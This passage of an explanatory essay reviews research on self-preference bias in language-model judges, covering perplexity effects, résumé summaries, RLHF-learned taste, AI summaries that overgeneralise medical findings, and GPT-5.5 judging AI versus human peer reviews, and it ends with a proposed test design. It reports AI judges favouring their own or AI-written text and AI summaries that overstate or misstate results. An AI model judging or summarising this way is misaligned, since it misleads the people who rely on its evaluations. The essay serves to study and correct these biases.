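*P* is the probability the model gives token *y*ₜ after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens, and the sum is over all tokens. A four-token text with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Because a model writes by choosing likely tokens, its own text tends to have low perplexity for that model.

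#### Measuring bias against human preferences

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea with data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They first measured how much each model favoured its own answers, using the human choices as the standard:

bias = (agreement with people when they preferred the judge's answer) − (agreement when they preferred the other answer)

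When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 cases, or 42.5%. Its bias was therefore 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52, the highest of the eight models tested. Three models had negative scores, meaning they tended to undervalue their own answers.

This measure can show a bias where none exists. Suppose that a model's answers are better in 90% of pairs, and that people and the model each identify the better answer 80% of the time, independently and regardless of who wrote it. The model would agree with people 78% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 38% of the time when they preferred the other one. The measured bias would be the difference, 0.40, even though the model has no self-preference. This happens because many of the human choices against a stronger model are mistakes, which a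 good judge will not repeat. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs, so this effect probably explains part of its measured bias of 0.52.

#### The effect of perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Most of the six open models they tested tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. Newer Llama models showed the same pattern. Most of the original six chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers with a similar perplexity difference, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship. The researchers could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, so the explanation remains untested for the most biased judge in the study.

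The data also cannot show that low perplexity caused the preference, because a predictable answer may also be clearer, more conventional or more often correct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of style. According to Żatuchin, it found that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Wording therefore affects the preference, although rewriting could disrupt self-recognition as well as familiarity.

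Two 2026 studies suggest that familiarity does not fully explain the preference. Pombal and colleagues compared answers that judges found about equally predictable. In the most predictable quarter of the programming answers, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48. For medical answers it was 1.03, but the open models showed little self-preference there to begin with. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, judges did not significantly favour their own choices once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and each judge's strictness, even though those choices should have been the most familiar to them. This result is weaker evidence about abstracts, because a list of ingredients has no sentences for a judge to find familiar.

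Judges could also favour other models' text because it is familiar. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that, because models are trained on overlapping text, using a judge from a different family may not remove the bias. Żatuchin also cites studies that excluded each judge's own text and still found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 percentage points. Similar training and phrasing can explain this preference, but self-recognition can do so only if a judge mistakes text from other models in its family for its own.

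### Justified and unjustified self-preference

A strong model should often prefer its own answer, because its answer is often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined how much self-preference is justified, using maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers can be checked. Eleven Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models compared their answers with those of seven other models. To separate good judgement from bias, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

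Models that were better at solving problems preferred their own answers more often, but they were also better at judging answers. The correlation between the two abilities was between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the task. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own maths answer over another, its answer was correct about 97% of the time. On the other two tasks, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right in 81% to 89% of such choices.

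A judge's preference for its own answer is unjustified when that answer is wrong and the other is right. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer in 86% of these cases on the maths problems and 73% on the multiple-choice questions. Larger models tended to make this mistake more often than smaller ones, especially on those two tasks.

The 97% and 86% figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong when its opponent is right. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 96. If it also chooses its own answer in 86% of the four pairs where the opponent is right, it picks itself about 99.4 times, and 96.5% of those choices are justified. A judge can therefore be right nearly every time it favours itself and still favour itself in most of the pairs where its own answer is wrong.

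Some of these mistakes happen because the problem is hard, not because of who wrote the answer. A model that cannot solve a problem will also struggle to recognise the correct solution. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the maths test, only 2 of 11 models significantly favoured their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B was one of them, with a difference of 20 percentage points.

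GPT-5 was also both accurate and biased towards its own answers in Pombal and colleagues' data. On programming tasks, 97% of its verdicts were correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to accept its own incorrect answers as those of unrelated models. Its incorrect answers were harder to judge than most, but among answers of similar difficulty the ratio was still mostly between 7 and 15.

Chen and colleagues found that having the judge reason before its verdict reduced unjustified self-preference. Later, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

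A judgement about an abstract is harder to check than a maths answer. Reading the paper can reveal factual errors, but there is no correct answer about which of two accurate abstracts is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that win rates alone cannot separate a judge's ability from its bias. According to Żatuchin, that study compared answers of equal quality and found that only eight of 20 judges favoured their own text, while nine favoured the alternative.

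### The résumé experiment

Résumés are closer to abstracts, because they also summarise facts the writer is supposed to leave unchanged. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools became common. They removed the summary at the top of each one and had language models write a new summary from the rest. They then showed a model the human summary and its own, in random order, and asked it to choose the stronger one.

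Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?*, a blog post that quotes the study's original abstract, gives a self-preference of 68% to 88% with content quality controlled. The revised paper gives 67% to 82%. These are not preference rates. They are the chance that the model chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the human one. If *b* is this difference, the preference rate is

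*p* = (1 + *b*) / 2

The original range therefore corresponds to preference rates of 84–94%, and the revised range to about 84–91%. Both ranges are for the larger models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. For Mistral 7B, the difference was 28%, or a preference rate of 64%. The smallest Llama model showed no significant preference for its own summaries.

The quality controls were mostly measurable features of the text, including length, word choice, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, which cannot fully capture how well a summary presents a candidate. The human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, and many job applicants have little practice writing them, so the models may well have written better ones. This could help explain why the preference was stronger for résumé summaries than for abstracts, which researchers write as part of their job.

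Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when these people preferred the human-written one. This is better evidence of bias than the statistical controls. But only three people judged each type of comparison, and some of their judgments were probably the kind of mistake that inflates Wataoka and colleagues' measure.

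Most of what Xu and colleagues call self-preference may be a preference for AI writing in general. The main test compared a model's own summary only with a human one. When the alternative came from another model, the preference was much weaker and less consistent. With the statistical controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 percentage points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these own-text preferences was statistically significant when the researchers used human judgements to control for quality.

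The researchers suspect self-recognition, partly because the bias shrank when they told the judge to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 79% to 30%. However, in the same instruction they also told the judge to focus only on the quality of the content. That could make any judge give less weight to style, whether or not it had recognised the author.

When models polished the existing human summaries instead of writing new ones, most still favoured the version they had edited, though usually less strongly. In a simulated hiring process that used new summaries, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist.

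### Taste learned from human ratings

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters at different companies have similar tastes, chatbots from those companies should learn similar styles. The chatbots may also favour these styles when they act as judges.

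This process can turn a weak human preference into a strong model preference. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites evidence that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of comparisons in public training data. Reward models trained on such data linked length with quality much more strongly. If raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and length is the only clue, the best prediction for every pair is the longer one, so a judge that has to pick a winner could choose the longer text every time.

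*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters, GPT-4 and open preference models are all biased towards formatting such as lists and bold text. Abstracts rarely contain such formatting, so a shared bias against cautious wording is more relevant. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements lower still. Human raters also disliked hedging but did not favour added certainty. Models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while models without that training used more expressions of doubt.

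All six AI reviewers in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues also penalised cautious wording. If chatbots learned from human raters to avoid hedging, AI-written abstracts may hedge less than human ones, and model judges may score them higher as a result.

A model trained on human preferences may still not share them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated several superficial features of answers and found that the preference model disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. A judge may also learn to favour particular models' writing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models pick up the styles of the models that wrote the answers in their training data, and notes that Llama, Qwen and Gemma are heavily represented there.

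Models from different companies seem to share preferences and errors. Żatuchin cites Wu and colleagues' study of how AI search engines choose web content, in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of their preference rules. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, judges from five families tended to wrongly pass the same answers, even on criteria that every model's answer had failed. Shared training on human ratings could cause this, and so could learning from much of the same text.

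### Which explanations fit the preference for abstracts

Self-recognition explains the results for abstracts poorly. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, the five models chose other models' abstracts about as often as their own. Human readers, who had written none of the abstracts, also leaned towards GPT-4's.

Familiarity can explain why a model favours other models' abstracts only if those abstracts are predictable to it. That is plausible, but a judge's own abstracts should still be the most familiar to it, so it should choose them most often. Llama, Mixtral and Qwen instead preferred GPT-4's. Familiarity could explain this only if GPT-4's abstracts were more predictable to those models than their own. Researchers could check this by calculating the abstracts' perplexity under each model, which is easy because all three are open models. The human preference would need a separate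 cause, such as processing fluency.

Shared training fits both findings more easily. Different models could have learned the same taste from similar raters, and GPT-4 may have been the best at writing text that suits it. Human readers would share this taste, but less strongly. If most readers slightly prefer the AI-written abstract in a typical pair, a judge that predicts the majority's choice will pick it much more often than individual readers do. This could produce a gap like that between 61% and 78% even if models and people liked the same things.

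The preference may also reflect better writing, which would appeal to judges from every model family and, less consistently, to people. That would explain why GPT-4's abstracts did best and why larger models preferred them more strongly. But the judges saw only the abstracts, so they could respond to clarity and apparent completeness, not to faithfulness to the paper. The medical studies from 2023 found that AI-written abstracts could read well and still leave out or misstate the main result.

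Both quality and shared training have trouble explaining the results for product descriptions. People usually preferred the human-written descriptions, while models strongly preferred GPT-4's. If GPT-4's descriptions were better, people should have liked them too. Shared training can explain the result only if models learned a taste from ratings of chatbot answers and then applied it to advertising, where people want something else. That is quite possible, so shared training is somewhat more convincing than quality as a single explanation for the models' behaviour. The two explanations fit the results for abstracts alone about equally well.

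Comparing a model before and after its training on human ratings would help separate three possible explanations: shared taste, familiarity and quality. Developers of open models often release both versions, so researchers could have each choose between the same pairs of abstracts. If the preference for AI-written abstracts appeared only after that training, this would support shared taste, especially if the earlier version was just as good at spotting factual errors. If the earlier version already had the preference, familiarity or quality would be more likely.

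## How to tell a biased judge from a judge that is right

People and models both chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than the human ones. Their agreement is good evidence that those abstracts were better only if people and models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a model each pick the better of two abstracts 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%, so they are right about 84% of the time when they agree (0.49 / 0.58). If they make all the same mistakes, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

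AI reviewers and human readers probably share some mistakes. Chatbots learn some of their preferences from human ratings, and both human raters and AI reviewers give lower scores to cautious wording. Readers can also like an abstract that misreports the paper. Hwang and colleagues' assessors found GPT-3.5's abstracts the most readable, although most of those abstracts failed to report the main result properly. Cheng and colleagues found wrong conclusions in 3 of 30 AI-written abstracts.

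### Fluent summaries that overstate the findings

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured a subtler kind of unfaithfulness, in which a summary broadens the original's conclusion. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their source texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. A summary could broaden a conclusion by dropping the reference to a specific group, so that the result seemed to apply to everyone of that kind, by changing the past tense to the present, or by turning a finding into a recommendation.

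One abstract, for example, concluded that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for these patients.

Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table gives the share for summaries of the same abstracts, produced first with a simple request and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

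| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table worse except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude models in general stayed closest to the originals.

The summaries of full articles are closer to AI-written abstracts, because the model had to condense a whole paper. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in these summaries as in summaries of the same articles by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

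A broader conclusion can be correct. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broader even if only its tense had changed, and they did not check whether the evidence supported it. They tested their newest models in March 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Still, Li, Wang and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores when the papers claimed a broader scope. Broadening a conclusion could therefore make an abstract less faithful and improve its chances with an AI reviewer.

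### A parallel case: human and AI-written reviews

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) tested whether a model judge was biased or right, using paper reviews rather than abstracts. The study took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their reviews as high or very high quality.

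Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers in two setups, one with only the instructions the human reviewers had received and one with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI-written reviews without being told which were which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

Claude's reviews with web search won 132 pairs and the human reviews won none. In the other two pairs, the verdict changed with the order in which the reviews were shown. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that one of the paper's graphs appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a discrepancy the paper does not explain. Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each, without knowing the source, and chose the AI-written review in 26 of 30 judgements.

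新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, notes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time but with each other only 80% of the time. This says little about GPT-5.5's judgement. A judge that always picks the AI-written review will agree with the editors exactly as often as they pick it, which was 26 times out of 30, or 87%. The editors' agreement with each other is also close to what chance would produce. If each had picked the AI-written review 86.7% of the time and otherwise voted at random, two editors would have agreed in

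0.867² + 0.133² ≈ 0.77

or 77% of comparisons. The editors shared a general preference for the AI-written reviews, but there is little sign that they agreed on which human reviews were the exceptions.

#### Testing whether style explained the result

King and Worthington cite Laurito and colleagues' experiment as a reason to suspect a model judge of bias, and they tested several explanations for the result, not all of which involve bias. The table's first five rows come from 新智元's account, and the last comes from Dolan (2026), *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

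| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI-written reviews were longer | Compared 44 pairs of similar length | AI-written review won all 44 |
| GPT-5.5 liked the AI style | Had Claude rewrite the human reviews in an AI style | Still no human wins, and the average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 |
| Some human reviews were poor | Compared 28 close pairs from the top 40% of human reviews | No human wins |
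| Claude had seen the published papers in training | Compared older and newer papers, without web search | 8.2 for papers up to 2022, 8.1 for 2025–26 |
| The result depended on one judge | Had Claude and GPT swap roles in 416 comparisons | AI-written reviews won over 90% with either judge |
| GPT-5.5 had not seen the papers | Gave it the full manuscripts | AI-written review won at least 132 of 134 pairs |

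The rewriting test, which puts human reviews into an AI style, is the most useful test for bias. Claude's reviews averaged 8.7 out of 10 and the human reviews 6.0. If style had caused much of this difference, rewriting the human reviews should have raised their scores substantially. It did not raise them substantially, so style probably had little to do with the result.

GPT-5.5 may instead have favored reviews that covered more. Many human reviewers did not comment on figures and tables, and human reviews averaged 2.95 on this criterion, compared with 7.57 for Claude's. On advice about sources, human reviews averaged 4.73 and Claude's averaged 9.55, but Claude won only 62% of these comparisons when it could not search the web. Covering more is useful to an author, but only up to a point.

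The best evidence that the AI-written reviews were better in at least one respect is that they misstated the papers less often. The researchers split the human reviews and the reviews Claude wrote without web search into separate claims about the papers, and had a model check each claim against the manuscript. It found errors in 152 of 956 checks of human claims (15.9%) and 57 of 1,039 checks of Claude's (5.5%). A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. People rechecked 90 of the verdicts and agreed with 87, and the checking model caught all 258 false statements the researchers had planted. Newer models may therefore misreport papers less than the earlier studies of abstracts suggest, although this check would not necessarily catch an overstated conclusion.

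#### Objections to the study

The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models think alike, so one model is a poor judge of another's review. Having Claude and GPT swap roles does not solve this, because both could share the same taste. Li cites Baumann and colleagues, who used a detector to separate human-written from AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 and compared how well each kind predicted the conference's decisions. Across 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, average human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for average AI scores. The gap was smaller (80% and 75%) for papers with at least two reviews of each kind. The people who made the decisions had both kinds of review, so the figures may partly reflect which reviews they relied on rather than which were better.

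The editors' votes and the accuracy check are better evidence against this objection, since neither depends on GPT-5.5's preferences. But Heng Li also objects that the editors had not read the papers closely and so could not judge the scientific depth of the reviews. The only evidence against this in the study is GPT-5.5's verdicts with the full manuscripts, since no human judge compared the reviews after reading the paper. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields and that a model had generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, though he credits the researchers with many other checks.

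Heng Li's third objection is that nobody has tested AI reviews in an ordinary review cycle, where authors must respond to every point. King and Worthington accept that they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Turner (2026) is more favourable in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, but also limits the result to helping authors improve their papers and leaves publication decisions to human editors.

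Heng Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally find human reviews better, but the evidence he cites is mixed. In one study, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. But in the AAAI pilot, Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses and found that people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, even though the reviews were labelled as AI. Respondents said the AI reviews' main weaknesses were poor judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and wordiness, all of which a judge that rewards coverage could easily miss.

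GPT-5.5's preference was therefore probably not a bias towards AI style. It was at least partly right, because the AI-written reviews contained fewer errors. It is still unclear whether those reviews were better on the points that matter most to a paper.

### A sound test for abstracts

The existing experiments on abstracts cannot separate bias from good judgement as well as this. A better one would combine seven steps.

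1. Ask people and models the same question, such as which paper belongs in a literature review, and let both answer "no preference". A gap between them then cannot come from the question or from how researchers count undecided answers.
2. Fix the content. The researchers list each paper's main findings, numbers and caveats, and both abstracts must report all of them equally strongly. This rules out a preference for the more informative abstract, or for the bolder one.
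3. Match the length of the two abstracts, so that neither wins by saying the same thing at greater length.
4. Show each pair in both orders. A model can judge the same pair twice, but a person will remember it, so half of the readers should see each order. Order bias then cannot create a preference.
5. Use judges from several model families, including some that wrote none of the abstracts. If those judges have the same preference, self-preference is not the cause.
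6. Recruit experts in the papers' fields as well as general readers. This shows whether the preference depends on knowing the subject. It also takes far more than six people. With the spread of 10 points between readers assumed earlier, 50 readers who judge 20 pairs each would give a margin of error of about 4 points.
7. Include pairs in which one abstract is known to be better, because the researchers have put a serious error in the other. They could reverse a result, leave out a side effect or extend a finding to people whom the study did not cover.

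The last step removes the need to treat human opinion as the standard. The researchers put the error in the AI-written abstract in half of these pairs and in the human one in the other half, so a judge that is always right will choose the AI-written abstract exactly 50% of the time. Let *a* be the rate at which a judge picks the sound abstract when it is AI-written, and *h* the rate when it is human-written. Then

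accuracy = (*a* + *h*) / 2

preference rate = (*a* + 1 − *h*) / 2

If *a* is 95% and *h* is 65%, the judge is right in 80% of pairs and chooses the AI-written abstract in 65%. The 15 points above 50% are bias, regardless of which abstracts people prefer. A judge that makes many random mistakes will have low accuracy but a preference rate near 50%, as long as the errors are equally hard to spot in both kinds of abstract. This method avoids the problem with Wataoka and colleagues' measure, which could show bias in an unbiased judge.

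Chen and colleagues used a similar method with maths problems, which have one correct answer. Researchers can apply it to abstracts by planting errors, but this doesn't show which of two accurate abstracts is better. To compare accurate abstracts, they could test what readers learn from each version, as Ryba and colleagues did with their students.

The test should include errors of different sizes. Nearly any judge will notice when an abstract calls a helpful drug harmful, but a missing caveat is closer to the mistakes models actually make. If a judge catches the large errors but prefers the AI style despite the small ones, the results will show roughly how much unfaithfulness the judge accepts for the sake of style.

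### Remedies for model judges

If style causes the bias, rewriting both texts in a common style should reduce it. In *Beyond the Surface*, this cut self-preference by a third to a half. Rewriting made almost no difference in King and Worthington's study, probably because style was not causing the result there. When rewriting abstracts, a model may drop caveats or broaden conclusions, as most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested did when summarising. Someone would have to check the rewrites against the originals.

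Using judges from other model families is a reasonable remedy for self-preference, but it would probably do little for abstracts, because the five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment chose each other's abstracts about as often as their own. Averaging the judgments of several models reduces the effect of their individual preferences but not of a preference they share. Adding human judges may help more. In Baumann and colleagues' data, human and AI scores together predicted the conference's decisions better than either did alone, ranking an accepted paper above a rejected one about 88% of the time. This is weak evidence, though, because the conference based its decisions partly on both sets of scores.

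Another remedy, giving the judge the full paper, is not enough by itself. AI reviewers in the rewording experiments had the whole paper and still gave confident versions higher scores, and GPT-5.5's choices between reviews hardly changed when it saw the manuscripts. Checking each claim separately seems more promising, since this caught all 258 planted errors. But those errors reversed the meaning of statements by changing a few words, and a reversal is probably easier to detect than a slight overstatement.

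Checking individual claims also misses what an abstract leaves out. An abstract that never mentions a drug's side effects can pass with no errors, so the judge needs a list of what the abstract should report, such as the checklist that Hwang and colleagues used for medical trials. None of these checks is possible in a literature search where the judge can get only the abstract.

### The cost to authors who write without AI

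If AI reviewers favor AI-written prose, authors need AI help to compete. A preference rate of 61% means models choose the AI-written abstract about 1.6 times as often as the human one, and the 78% rate for GPT-4's abstracts means about 3.5 times as often. These figures come from pairs of abstracts for the same paper, so the advantage should be smaller when the papers differ. Sharma and colleagues found little sign of this advantage in real conference reviews after controlling for quality.

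The advantage is arguably unfair because it has nothing to do with the research. Researchers would pay the "gate tax" that Laurito and colleagues warn of to satisfy a preference that may not help any human reader. Once everyone paid it, they would have to keep paying without gaining any advantage.

Authors may also change more than their prose. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns that treating good research habits as universal requirements draws authors' attention away from work that earns no credit, such as better theory or exploratory research. This could become a practical problem if journals adopt King and Worthington's suggestion, quoted by Turner, that authors generate a review with the journal's own prompt and submit it with the paper. Authors could then revise the paper until the review was favorable, and some would state their claims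 more firmly if that improved the review. The proposal also includes a second AI review with a private prompt, which would make this harder but not impossible.

The opposite case starts from existing differences in writing ability. Someone who writes in a second language, or has had little training in scientific writing, may do excellent research and describe it badly. A chatbot costs much less than a professional editor, and its edits can make the work easier for everyone to understand. If AI reviewers reward that improvement, they are rewarding something useful, and authors who couldn't get good editing before gain the most.

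This is a strong argument for letting authors use AI, but a weaker defence of AI reviewers that favour AI prose. The AI reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested favoured confident wording but did not significantly favour native-like English. Second-language authors may therefore gain little with an AI reviewer if they use AI only to make correct English sound more native, while any author could gain more by removing expressions of doubt. Human reviewers may penalise non-native English, if the preliminary result from Politzer-Ahles and colleagues holds up, so AI editing probably helps second-language authors most when people review their work.

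AI prose does not guarantee success with human editors either. The peer-review newsletter Scalene quotes Lamar Pierce's account of the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions have risen by 42% since the launch of ChatGPT, almost entirely because of manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text. Editors reject most of these without sending them to reviewers, but they still have to read them, so authors who write without AI may wait longer for a decision.
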